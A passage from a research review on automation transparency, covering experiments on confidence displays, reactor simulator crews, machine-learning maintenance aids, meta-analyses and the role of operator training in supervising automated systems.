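Showing students the confidence figures had no detectable effect on how often they followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted Caskade. Students who saw the figures followed 61% of the bad advice, compared with 51% for those who did not, but the groups were so small that this difference could well be due to chance.

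The displayed confidence may have varied too little to be useful. Caskade was always right on the easiest problems and wrong on about four in ten of the hardest, but its displayed confidence varied by no more than 15 percentage points. A student who took the figures literally would have doubted perfect advice almost as much as advice that was often wrong. The experiment therefore shows that this display did not help, but it is weaker evidence against confidence estimates that match the system's reliability.

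Students relied on Caskade less when the problem was harder, although Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite. The students may have learned from feedback that Caskade made more errors on hard problems, or they may have overestimated their own ability to solve them.

### Raw data behind a snow forecast

Showing the data behind a recommendation might help people catch errors that a statement of confidence can't reveal. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, tested this with snow forecasts. Students decided whether to close a school, which they were supposed to do if at least six inches of snow would fall. Following the forecast gave the right decision in either 70% or 90% of cases.

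With some forecasts, students also saw symbols for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showing whether the wind would carry the storm to the school. Short ran two experiments that differed in what these data could reveal:

- In the first experiment, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This represents a system that reasons correctly about weather that then turns out differently.
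- In the second, the data agreed with the snow that actually fell. This represents a system that has good data and miscalculates, so a student who could read the data could catch the error.

When the data only repeated the forecast, students made less accurate decisions with them than without them. They followed the forecast about as often as before, so they must have chosen less well when to depart from it. When the data could expose errors, students followed the forecast less often, but they did not know when to reject it, and their decisions were no more accurate.

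The ship's false echo resembles the first experiment. Showing the officer data from a second sensor would be more like the second experiment, because she could then find the error if she knew how to read the data.

Short's students had little chance to learn that. Nobody told them how the number of symbols pointing to heavy snow related to inches of snowfall, and several said that the data confused them. Each block contained only ten forecasts. The forecasts with data also used different snowfall figures from those without, which could have affected accuracy because students did worse when a forecast was close to six inches. The difference in accuracy between the two experiments fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), so it is suggestive at best.

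In the first experiment, 78% of the students still preferred forecasts that came with data, and 55% thought those forecasts were more accurate, although forecasts without data were equally reliable.

### Who benefits, and who should choose

Averages can hide large differences between operators. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports another experiment in which people chose uncrewed vehicles with an aid's help. Seeing more of the aid's reasoning helped participants judge its advice more accurately if they had more attention control, which is the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. It did not help participants with less attention control.

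An employer could select operators with good attention control or train operators to read the display. Designers could also make the display less demanding. In the vehicle task, for instance, the screen could list the conditions shown on the map beside those included in the aid's calculation, so that an omission would be easier to see. The experiment does not show which of these would work, but it does suggest that a display that helps the average participant may not help a particular operator.

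One way to accommodate differences between operators is to let each decide when to see an explanation. Controllers in the ARTIMATION project wanted explanations hidden until they asked for them, and Vogl and colleagues recommended a similar approach for Army pilots. Tatasciore and colleagues expected this to work partly because people may read information more carefully when they have asked for it than when it is already on the screen.

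Two experiments tested the idea, one with 73 students and the other with 88. Students completed some missions with the less transparent display, some with the more transparent one, and some with their choice of display. When they had a choice, students in the first experiment previewed each mission and rated its difficulty before choosing. In the second, they started with the less transparent display and could click for more at any time.

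Students chose the more transparent display in 41% of missions, although it did not slow them down or clutter the screen. Across both experiments, 33 of the 161 students never asked for it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, students asked for it more often when they had rated the mission as difficult, but not when more money was at stake.

Being able to choose whether to ask did not improve participants' judgement of the aid's advice. In the first experiment, students also reported more workload in the missions where they had this choice, perhaps because it gave them one more decision to make.

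These experiments were not a fair test of whether choice adds to the benefit of transparency, because the more transparent display did not improve students' sensitivity even when they had no choice. In the first experiment, the researchers mixed the two displays at random, which may have kept students from developing a way of using either. In the second, the researchers separated the displays, and students decided faster but no more accurately. When the researchers combined results from all their work with this task, however, the more transparent display did improve accuracy.

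Letting operators choose also assumes they can tell when they need help. The students asked for more help when a mission looked difficult, but an aid can also be wrong about a mission that looks easy. For instance, a false echo dead ahead would look to the officer like a simple head-on meeting, so she would have no particular reason to open the explanation.

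## Whether the benefit holds across systems and tasks

Most of the people who judged advice in these experiments were students choosing between two vehicles or two turns, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for the systems and staff of a shipping company or a power plant. Designers can apply transparency wherever automation is hard to follow if its benefit is general, but if each result depends on the particular display, success with one system is weak evidence about the next.

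### Licensed crews in a reactor simulator

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room. In two of the experiments, the displays revealed automation that works on single components of the plant:

- *interlocks*, which block an action until some condition holds;
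- *controllers*, which keep a quantity such as a water level near its target;
- *limitations* and *protections*, which keep equipment within safe bounds or shut it down;
- automatic programs, which carry out short sequences such as starting a pump.

Suppose an operator orders a valve to open and it stays shut. The valve might be stuck, or an interlock might be holding it closed because a pump is not running. She can't tell which from the valve's position, and may send someone to inspect a working valve. If a symbol beside the valve shows the interlock, she knows to start the pump.

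Both experiments found benefits for crew performance, and Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the results "appear to validate" the principle for component-level automation. They suggest that transparency compensates for the harm automation does when it affects the plant without operators seeing it. The valve example suggests why this might work. An interlock has a simple condition and a simple effect, so a small symbol can fully explain it. The interlock also affects something the operator is trying to do at that moment, and she may have no quicker way to learn the reason.

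In the remaining experiment, automation carried out procedures for the crews, who followed its work on dedicated displays. The benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore urge caution in extending the principle to *agent-oriented* automation, which pursues a goal through many steps instead of regulating one component.

### The program that ran the start-up

A talk Jamieson gave in Oslo in April 2011 probably describes the same experiment. The talk concerns a program that carried out procedures and had its own displays. The date also fits, because Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded and distracted operators.

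Jamieson's slides in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011) show Plant Automation, a program built at the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway. The program worked through the start-up procedure to bring the reactor to 50% power. When it met a problem, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine shaft, it paused and held the plant in its current state. The operator then had to solve the problem and press "Continue".

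One display used circles to show the status of the program's planned activities, with details of the current steps and any alarms. Another divided the start-up procedure into sectors, so the crew could see how far it had got.

Operators liked the design, which they thought gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and the displays raised their trust in the automation. But overall task performance was no better with the program than without it, and detection was worse. Operators also found the strategy unclear when the program had paused, and they wanted more control over it.

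The crew has to act during a pause, so the displays seem to have worked best while nothing was wrong. The poorer detection is harder to interpret, because the slides compare crews who had the program with crews who did not. The displays may have distracted operators from the plant, or operators may have watched the plant less closely because a program was running it. Bainbridge would have expected the second effect whatever the displays showed.

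### Why the procedure experiment came out differently

One explanation is that the kinds of automation differ. An interlock symbol explains what is blocking an operator who is still running the plant herself. When she watches Plant Automation, she has to keep track of a long series of steps that the system carries out, compare them with what she would have done, and be ready to take over.

In his talk, Jamieson contrasted two ways of designing for automation. Designers who think of it as a machine see its opacity as the problem and try to make it visible, while those who think of it as an agent see its isolation as the problem and try to make it *directable*, so that people can influence what it does. He also listed ten requirements that Klein, Woods and three colleagues set out in 2004 for an agent to be a good team player. These include making its status and intentions obvious, accepting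 direction, negotiating, and helping to manage its partners' attention. A display of what the program is doing does not meet many of these requirements, and the operators' wish for more control fits this account.

Another explanation is that the information appeared on a dedicated display, so operators had to look away from the plant to read it. Van de Merwe and colleagues took this view and argued that designers should build the added information into the displays operators already use.

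Skraaning and colleagues' remark about overload suggests instead that there was too much to read. The difference matters for design, because moving the same information onto the plant's process displays would help if its location was the problem, but might make matters worse if there was already too much on the screens.

The three experiments cannot show whether the benefit holds across systems and tasks, because the type of automation and the type of display changed together. The table is based on the assumption that the component information appeared among the ordinary plant displays, as the contrast with "dedicated" displays implies.

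| | Information among the plant displays | Information on dedicated displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation of single components** | Benefits in two experiments | Not tested |
| **Automation that carries out procedures** | Not tested | Benefits did not reappear |

An experiment that showed Plant Automation's activity on the ordinary displays would fill the lower left cell. If the benefits returned, the dedicated displays probably explain their absence. If they did not, the kind of automation or the amount of information would be a better explanation, and the researchers could distinguish between these two by showing less information.

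What the crews already knew may also have mattered. Licensed operators have learned the start-up procedure, so a display of the next step may have told them little they could not have worked out. An interlock's influence on a valve is much harder to guess. This explanation would fit the experiments on awareness, where displays helped most when they showed people something they could not easily infer.

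Results from other fields suggest that transparency can help people work with agent-like automation. A ship's collision-avoidance system is more like Plant Automation than like an interlock, since it interprets a situation, plans a manoeuvre and carries it out. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators had better situation awareness when the system's display was more transparent. Mercado and colleagues tested a planning system that was also agent-like, and found that people made better decisions when they saw the reasons for its plans.

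But those participants examined one decision at a time, while the reactor crews had to follow a program through a whole procedure and also watch the plant. Long sequences of automatic actions may cause problems when they are shown on separate screens, even if neither the length nor the separate screens would do much harm alone. That seems more likely than a general rule about agents, but it is a guess because the studies differ in many other ways.

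The question matters in practice for nuclear plants. Skraaning and colleagues describe computer-based procedures under development in the United States that keep the operator's place, do calculations and check that the operator has the correct component. Each of these functions is small, but a system that also carried out the steps would be closer to Plant Automation.

### A rationale for replacing a pump

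Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who wrote her doctoral thesis on transparency at the University of Toronto, tested an aid that learned from data, which interlocks and start-up programs don't need to do. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* describes her experiment and the meta-analysis that followed it.

The aid was for *condition-based maintenance*, in which technicians replace a part when sensor readings show wear, rather than at fixed intervals. The researchers trained a model on data from a hydraulic system to judge the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, which stores fluid under pressure. They adjusted the number and depth of the decision trees to make the model easier to understand.

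Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged which of three states a component was in. They used three versions of the aid's rationale:

- a graph of how heavily the model had weighted each feature of the data in that case;
- the decision rules that led to the output;
- both together.

Rajabiyazdi measured students' reliance on the aid, trust in it, task performance and workload. She found no evidence that giving a rationale improved any of these, and reached the same conclusion about reliance and task success in *Automation Transparency in a Machine Learning (ML)-based Decision Support System*.

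An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. By a standard calculation, if 24 people each use two displays, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the displays, but only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. Her description of the design also lists no version of the aid without a rationale, so comparing the three listed versions can show which kind of rationale works best, but not whether giving one helps at all.

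The students may also have had little to check the rationale against. If the aid recommends replacing a pump because its pressure has fallen below a threshold, a technician who knows the pressure sensor is faulty can see that the advice is doubtful, while a student who knows only what is on the screen can follow the rule but not judge it. Mercado and colleagues' participants, who did benefit from seeing reasons, could check them against intelligence messages.

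Rajabiyazdi lists conflicting earlier results. In a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues, people who saw more of a machine-learning system's rationale performed worse but reported understanding it better. Designers who judged that display only by users' reported understanding would have kept it.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Sargent, Walters and Wickens reported benefits of transparency in a 2023 meta-analysis of 81 studies. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, completed the same year, Rajabiyazdi reported that the ten studies in one of her analyses do not justify concluding that transparency improves task performance on average.

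She included only experiments that randomly assigned participants to conditions, put them in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability, and treated transparency as disclosing information about the automation. Each experiment also had to measure task performance, trust, workload, situation awareness or reliance. It had to make at least one of three comparisons, in which the more transparent display showed one, two, or more than two types of information that the other display did not.

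She began with 660 articles on seeing-into transparency, of which 34 met her inclusion criteria. Another 629 articles from reference lists yielded ten more. The 44 articles contained 46 eligible experiments, of which 38 measured trust and only 30 measured task performance.

| | Sargent, Walters and Wickens | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 46 eligible experiments, with ten studies in the analysis of performance described here |
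| Basis for comparing studies | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | The number of types of information that the display added |
| Outcomes analysed | Performance, workload, trust and situation awareness | Task performance |
| Conclusion | Transparency has benefits | No conclusion that it improves performance on average |

The two conclusions are compatible. Rajabiyazdi found that ten studies were too few to establish an average improvement, not that transparency makes no difference. A larger collection of studies might establish an improvement even if the underlying effect were the same.

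The two analyses may also have measured different effects. Rajabiyazdi's result appears to concern displays that differ by a single type of information. A display that adds a system's reasoning, predictions and uncertainty together may help more than a display that adds only one of them. A broad analysis that includes such displays could therefore find a larger benefit, but what produced it would be less clear, as in the experiments on the SAT model.

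Both results call for caution. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can make the average effect look larger than it is. When Rajabiyazdi presented her work, she had not yet assessed this bias or the quality of the studies. She also warned that some researchers had reported their results incompletely or in a form she could not use. Her description of the other meta-analysis as making only "partial statistical claims" is not independent, because she was comparing it with her own work.

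*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a more recent synthesis on a related question, combined 35 studies of *adaptive automation*, which changes the division of work between person and machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and reduced workload by about 0.50.

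Johnson coded each system's transparency as low, moderate or high according to whether its interface showed the current mode and the reason for it. She reports that transparency was consistently associated with success, and recommends showing operators the mode and preferably the reason. This association is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the display, because transparent systems may also be better designed in other ways, such as being easier to override. The figure of 0.35 measures the benefit of adaptive automation, not of transparency.

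### A positive average and an uncertain next system

Even when the average effect of transparency is well established, its effect in a particular new system is uncertain. Rajabiyazdi allowed for this by using a *random-effects model*, which assumes that the true effect varies from study to study.

The model starts from an *effect size*, *d*, which is the difference between the average scores with two displays divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. At 0.2, someone of average skill using the transparent display would do better than about 58% of people using the other display.

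The result of study *i* then has three parts:

*d*ᵢ = *μ* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *μ* is the average true effect across all comparable systems. The term *u*ᵢ is how far this system's true effect lies from that average, perhaps because its display is unusually good or its operators are unusually busy. The term *e*ᵢ is chance error from testing a limited number of people. Testing more people shrinks *e*ᵢ but not *u*ᵢ, because *u*ᵢ reflects real differences between systems.

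From the results, an analyst can calculate two ranges that readers easily confuse:

confidence interval = *m* ± 1.96 × *SE*

prediction interval = *m* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + *SE*²)

In these formulas, *m* is the estimated average effect, *SE* is its standard error and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects. The multiplier *t* is about 2.3 for ten studies and 2.0 for 81. The confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average effect, and the prediction interval gives one for the true effect in the next comparable system.

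The figures below are invented. They assume an estimated average of 0.20 in both cases, a *τ* of 0.35, and about 80 people per study, split into two groups.

| Number of studies | 95% confidence interval for the average | 95% prediction interval for a new system |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 to 0.46 | −0.66 to 1.06 |
| 81 | 0.11 to 0.29 | −0.50 to 0.90 |

An estimate of 0.20 from ten studies has a confidence interval that includes zero, so the analyst can't conclude that transparency helps on average. The same estimate from 81 studies is clearly above zero. The two meta-analyses of 2023 could have disagreed for this reason alone, though their estimates may also have differed.

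The prediction interval hardly changes, and it ranges from serious harm to great benefit. If the true effects follow a bell curve with these figures, transparency would worsen performance in about 28% of systems. With height, too, measuring more people gives a better estimate of the average, but the next person measured may still be very short or very tall.

How much the true effects vary therefore matters as much as their average. According to the abstract of a talk Rajabiyazdi gave to TorCHI, a human–computer interaction group in Toronto, different versions of the transparency principle produced contradictory results even in similar contexts, and there is little evidence for a generalisable principle.

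That conclusion is fair if a "principle" has to work nearly everywhere. But it doesn't justify no longer showing operators the automation's reasons, since an effect can vary a lot and still be worth having in most systems.

### What a designer can infer

Whether to rely on the average depends on how many systems a decision covers. A regulator writing one rule for hundreds of products has good reason to use the average, because gains in some products can outweigh losses in others. Even then, the rule might need exceptions if the losses occurred in the most dangerous systems.

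The company that owns the officer's ships has one collision-avoidance system, so a positive average would make a transparent display sensible to try, but the company would need to test it before relying on it. Skraaning and colleagues reached a similar view about nuclear plants in 2020. They judged the technical basis for seeing-into transparency insufficient to guide design, because the designs and test results for the SAT model were inconsistent and the alternatives were largely untested. They also advised the nuclear industry to treat the research with caution, since nearly all of it came from military command and control. They knew of no analytical substitute for testing a display under realistic conditions.

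Researchers could make predictions more precise by finding out which features of a system explain the variation. If transparency reliably helped with component automation but not with automation that runs procedures, a designer could use the average for her own kind of system. Rajabiyazdi tried this by dividing ten studies in two ways. Dividing them by the number of tasks participants had to do gave groups of two, two and six. Dividing them by the skill required gave one study at the basic level, eight at the intermediate level and one at the high level. These groups are too small to show where transparency helps, and the single high-skill study is the closest to licensed crews and ships' officers.

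Experiments that vary such features directly are more informative. Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave people extra information with or without a recommendation, and the information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. A designer who removed the recommendation to encourage independent thought might therefore also lose the benefit of the information.

The experiment with navigators is a better guide for the officer's display than an average across studies of drones, robots and pumps. It still leaves out conditions she would face at work, such as a false echo or several ships turning at once. The company could add these in a simulator and compare the new display with the one officers already use. It should count the bad turns officers stop separately from the good turns they leave alone.

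## Whether transparency needs training to work

Suppose the officer's display marks an approaching vessel "head-on, radar only". If she has studied the collision-avoidance system, she knows that a radar echo alone triggered the turn and that she should check it against a second sensor. An untrained colleague may read the same words as a description of the traffic and let the ship turn. An experiment that tested the display only on untrained officers would find little benefit, mainly because nobody had taught them to read it.

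Lyons saw training and the interface as two opportunities to make a system transparent. He thought training on the system itself could be crucial for understanding why it exists and how it makes decisions. Exercises with the robot would then teach operators about its tasks, its surroundings and the division of work. He also advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because understanding it deeply could change how people see it and how much they rely on it.

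His warning is relevant to much of the evidence, because most of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed tested people without expertise in the task. These people might gain more or less from a display than trained operators would.

*Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment for the US Navy on how much automated crew members should tell an instructor who trains officers for the P-8A patrol aircraft. The researchers turned the mission into a fishing game so they could recruit from a larger pool of people. Forty-five participants each managed five drones and gave spoken orders to two of them. When a drone could not drop its line, the least transparent version reported only an error. The middle version added that the error concerned deployment, and the most transparent also gave the cause, such as having run out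 of spotted bait.

The fuller reports did not improve participants' catch or their awareness of the situation, and participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased. An instructor with years of experience would know most of the likely faults, so she might understand the cause immediately, or she might find the longer report a nuisance. The results don't show which, because they come from people playing an invented game.

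### Explaining before and after the task

The human factors researcher Christopher Miller has argued for moving part of the explanation to times when the operator is less busy, which he calls "displaced" transparency. *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (2022), by Barber, Reinerman-Jones, Lyons and a colleague, develops the idea for military systems.

Barber and colleagues worry, as do those who favour showing operators less, that a busy operator has no time or attention to spare for the automation's reasoning. They add that she has little capacity left to learn and remember how the system works. Even if she copes with the display during a demanding hour, her mental model may be unchanged at the end of it.

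Barber and colleagues therefore spread the explanation over four stages, starting with training and followed by a repeating cycle of briefing, task and debriefing. Their example is a system that defends an air base against small drones by proposing ways to stop each one. It ranks its proposals by a weighted score of factors such as time and the level of threat. The display shows which actions the system allows, but not why it has ruled out the others. Under some conditions the system can also act by itself, which confuses operators who don't know what those conditions are.

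A briefing could cover both gaps by teaching operators beforehand which rules of engagement apply in each zone around the base and when the system may act without asking. During the task, a small symbol could remind them of a rule they already know. Afterwards, they could replay the mission to see why the system acted as it did. Barber and colleagues expect operators to need less information on the screen as they gain experience.

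This would satisfy much of what both sides want, since operators would get the reasons without having to read them all during the task. But it works only for general knowledge. The officer cannot learn from a briefing what will set off a particular turn, and a debriefing comes after she has decided whether to stop it. Barber and colleagues note a similar limit in experiments, which cannot remove all information about the current task because operators need some of it to do their jobs.

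### Reconciling two models

A debriefing will be more efficient if it concentrates on what the operator has misunderstood. Barber and colleagues describe post-mission reviews as a way to repair operators' mental models, or synchronise them with the system. *Model reconciliation*, a method from automated planning research, is a more formal version of this idea. The planning program has its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model, and it searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make its plan look sensible to them.

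Here is an invented example. During the night, the officer's ship turned to starboard for a vessel that lay four degrees off the bow and was broadcasting its position by radio. The turn surprised her. In the morning she compares her beliefs with the system's rules:

| | What the officer believes | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a head-on encounter | 2 degrees off the bow | 5 degrees off the bow |
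| Radar echo with no matching broadcast | Ignores it | Turns to avoid it |
| Return to the planned track | As soon as the other vessel has passed | Five minutes after it has passed |

The operator classified the vessel as crossing, but the system used a different rule and classified it as head-on. Correcting her belief about that rule is enough to explain why the ship turned. Her other two beliefs are also wrong, but they didn't cause her surprise, so the shortest adequate explanation doesn't address them.

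The second belief is the most dangerous of the three, because an officer who thinks the system ignores unmatched echoes will not suspect that one caused the ship to turn for no apparent reason. Correcting her understanding only enough to explain last night's turn may do little to prepare her for next week's. Whoever debriefs her should also ask what else she expects the system to do, although this takes time.

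Sometimes the system's model is the one that needs correcting. If a ship's officer knows that someone has moved a buoy but the ship's chart still shows it in the old place, an explanation that persuades her to agree with the system would make her own model less accurate.

### What instruction does to a mental model

All of this assumes that instruction changes what operators believe. In *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, Politowicz, Sato and colleagues at NASA (2022) tested very brief instruction. Forty-eight students spent about four minutes reading 13 slides about a fictitious autopilot. The first ten slides were the same for everyone. For the basic group, the last three covered matters such as the economics of air transport. For the advanced group, they explained that the autopilot could change speed, and that an approaching aircraft's colour and angle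 of approach could cause collision avoidance to fail.

The students then rated how closely eight concepts were related, and the Pathfinder procedure turned each student's ratings into a network. Politowicz and colleagues compared the networks with one they had drawn themselves from the advanced slides. Their measure of overlap was

*C* = *X* / (*T* − *X*)

where *X* is the number of links that two networks share and *T* is the total number of links in both. If one network has 12 links, the other has 10 and they share 6, the overlap is 6 / (22 − 6), or about 0.38. Links that appear in only one network lower the score, so a student cannot raise it by connecting everything to everything else.

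| Average result | Basic group | Advanced group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links shared with the expected network | 4.4 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Overlap with the expected network | 0.32 | 0.37 | No |
| Overlap with others in the same group | 0.30 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Score on a quiz with ten questions | 5.3 | 6.3 | Yes |

The extra slides made the students' networks more alike and added, on average, slightly less than one expected link to each. The quiz had ten true-or-false questions, so guessing would average 5. The basic group scored barely above that, although its members had seen the material for six of the questions.

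Many students may not have had a stable mental model to measure. Pathfinder checks whether a person's ratings fit together, and about 42% of the basic group and 21% of the advanced group scored below the recommended minimum.

A few minutes of reading can change a mental model slightly but measurably. Nobody in the experiment used the autopilot, and Politowicz and colleagues recommend that future studies also measure performance.

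Two hours of training produced even less clear results with working operators. In *Effectiveness of Mental Model-Based Training for Complex System Operators*, Lin, Bai and Hao studied 46 men who ran a Chinese data centre for online transactions. Its system had five connected parts, and a fault in one could produce symptoms in all of them. Each operator judged which of ten symptoms were related. Twenty-three of the operators then attended training, a form of model reconciliation that used experts' knowledge instead of a program's rules. They examined a diagram of their own answers, compared it with their team's, and discussed how the team's differed from one based on experts' answers.

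About six weeks later, the trained operators' models were no closer to the experts' than those of the 23 untrained operators. But the second test used different symptoms, and agreement with the experts fell in both groups, from correlations of 0.37 and 0.39 to about 0.05 and 0.04. When nearly everyone scores close to zero, a test has little chance of detecting an improvement. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that one training session may also have been too little.

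The trained operators did report reflecting more on their work and consulting colleagues more often. The training might have caused this, but they had also just spent a month on rotating twelve-hour shifts in teams drawn from all five departments, while the comparison group worked ordinary office hours. Working long shifts beside specialists from other departments gives people more reason to ask them questions.

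### What a better model does for performance

The classic evidence that a better mental model improves performance comes from a much simpler machine. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983), a technical report that preceded their 1984 journal article, describes a study of people learning to use a control panel. Some memorised the operating procedures, while others first learned how the device behind the panel worked. Those who knew how it worked learned the procedures faster, remembered them better and found shortcuts more often.

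Suppose a switch selects which of two routes carries power to a lamp. If the lamp stays dark, someone who knows the layout will try the other route, while someone who has only memorised a list of steps needs another list for that fault.

In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, David Kieras argues that knowing how the device works helps because people can infer the exact steps for operating it, and that knowing the system's overall function or general principles is not important. His computer simulation of this process predicted how long people would pause before each action from how much inference the action required. The pauses that he and Bovair had recorded supported the predictions.

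This favours teaching the officer specific facts about the system over general ones. If she knows that an echo with no matching broadcast can make the ship turn, she can work out what to check. Knowing that the system combines data from several sensors gives her very little help in deciding what to do. The pauses also suggest that an operator who understands a device may still need time to work out what follows from what she knows. She might have to practise common inferences until they take almost no time.

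Kieras's finding about overall function probably does not apply to supervisors. Someone working a control panel has a set goal, and the panel has no goals of its own that might conflict with it. A supervisor needs to know the system's purpose to judge whether it is doing what it should.

The evidence is weaker for supervisory tasks. The AAA Foundation's experiment on adaptive cruise control cannot isolate the effect of training, because its drivers were selected as well as trained.

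### Testing training and transparency together

Even if training improves performance, it might do so equally with any display. To find out whether transparency needs training, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. In the simplest design, half the officers take a course on how the system decides and half do not. Half of each group then use a display with the system's reasons, and the other half use a display without them. The result that matters is the *interaction*:

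interaction = (gain from the display with training) − (gain from the display without training)

The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of bad turns that officers would stop under three accounts of how training and transparency combine.

| | Untrained, no reasons | Untrained, reasons | Trained, no reasons | Trained, reasons | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The display works only after training | 60 | 60 | 65 | 80 | +15 |
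| Each helps by itself | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| Training makes the display largely redundant | 60 | 75 | 75 | 77 | −13 |

Trained officers with the fuller display do about equally well in all three rows, so a company that tested only them could not tell which account was correct. It might pay for a course its officers did not need, or for a display that added almost nothing to the course.

*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, by Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, varied explanations and teaching independently in one experiment, though not with professional operators. In an online virtual mushroom hunt, 410 people had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones, with help from an AI system that identified mushrooms from pictures. Some participants saw explanations of its identifications, and some received a lesson on how the system worked.

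People who saw the explanations made better decisions, but the lesson made no difference to performance. Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues (2023) review three of their group's mushroom studies in *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* and also conclude that visual explanations can improve trust and decisions.

These results count against the strong claim that explanations help only people who have first been taught how the system works. If that were true, the lesson should have raised the average score, as training does in the first row of the table, but it didn't. One possible reason the lesson failed, based on Kieras's distinction, is that knowing how an AI system works in general may not reveal which mushrooms it will confuse.

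The experiment was better suited to testing the explanations and the lesson separately than to detecting an interaction between them. With 410 people in four equal groups, it had about an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.28 standard deviations. An interaction, which compares two differences, would have to be about 0.55 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. A brief lesson for online volunteers is also a poor substitute for a course that ship's officers take before months of work with the same system.

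In 2022, Barber and colleagues wrote that earlier work had not evaluated transparency outside the task itself, and they proposed a more realistic experiment with six groups. One group receives transparency in training, briefing, task and debriefing, another receives none, and each of the other four receives it at all but one stage. Comparing these four with the first group would show how much operators lose when an organisation leaves out one stage, which would help it decide where to spend money.

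To show whether the display needs the training, researchers would also need a seventh group that receives the same briefings and debriefings but no transparency in either training or the task. The existing group with no transparency cannot serve this purpose, because its members also miss the briefings and debriefings.

### Facts, practice and feedback

"Training" covers several activities that may have quite different effects. The NASA slides and the mushroom lesson both taught facts. An organisation can also train operators by having them practise, or by correcting them while they work.

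Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of practice in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Participants collected evidence about the movement patterns of ships with a machine-learning aid. People in such tasks often decide on too little evidence and use automation at the wrong times, so the researchers first made participants collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Later, participants could choose how much evidence to collect and whether to use the aid. They collected less evidence and used the aid less than they had during training, but still performed better than in trials without it.

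Some of the improvement may have come from the aid. Isolating the effect of practice would require comparing these participants with people who had the same aid but had never had to use it. The training was also meant to build good habits more than knowledge of the system. An officer could learn to check a second sensor before approving a turn without understanding why the first one fails. That habit might be enough for most turns, but she would have trouble adapting it to a new kind of fault.

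Feedback has been less effective. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants accepted or refused an aid's advice about uncrewed vehicles, as in the experiments by Loft's group. All participants used both a more transparent and a less transparent display. One group received a message to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate.

The more transparent display made decisions faster and more accurate, and it reduced workload. The message did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency. This experiment had a similar design to the one with officers, but used feedback instead of a course. It shows that transparency can help without this kind of coaching.

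Such a message could fail because it asks for more effort without teaching people what to look for. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's similar task, a student had to notice that a condition on the map was missing from the aid's graph. Someone who doesn't know that omissions matter could study the graph for a long time and find nothing wrong. Feedback that pointed out the missing symbol after each mistake would come closer to teaching this, and might work better.

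Practising with failures could combine the strengths of these methods. A simulator could show the officer a false echo, let her approve the turn, and then reveal that the sea was empty. She would learn what the fault looks like on her own screen, which she could not learn from a written fact, and she would have a reason to remember it. Lyons cites a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman as support for such training. People who worked with unreliable automation adopted better strategies for calibrating their trust than those who worked with highly reliable automation, who became more complacent.

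A simulator has to show failures far more often than they happen at sea, so officers may learn to intervene too often. Suppose one turn in five is false during training, and an officer learns to stop 80% of the false turns but also stops 10% of the good ones. At sea, only two turns in a thousand are false. If she behaves as she did in the simulator, she will stop one or two false turns and about a hundred good ones in every thousand. Her trainers would also have to teach her the true rate, and she might then stop checking. The effects of the practice are more likely to last if she learns a check that takes little time when nothing is wrong, such as glancing at the second sensor.

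### Limits of training

An officer who passes the course may not remember the material a year later, just as the drivers in Beggiato's road study forgot limits they never encountered. Briefings before each watch would help, though officers can stop paying attention to a briefing they have heard many times. Short monthly exercises, each with a different failure, might hold their attention better.

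After a software update, an officer can be wrong because she remembers her training course perfectly. If engineers reduce the limit for a head-on encounter from five degrees to three, she will confidently misjudge any vessel between three and five degrees. A new colleague with no expectations might do better by reading the label on the screen. Engineers can send her a note about a change to a handwritten rule, but if they retrain a system that learned its rule from examples, they may not be able to list what changed.

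The problem is worse with systems that change their behaviour during use. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* is about agents of this kind, which act by themselves and update their actions as new information arrives. Operators' understanding of such an agent can become wrong and need correcting long after the initial course, so the organisation has to budget for teaching as part of running the system.

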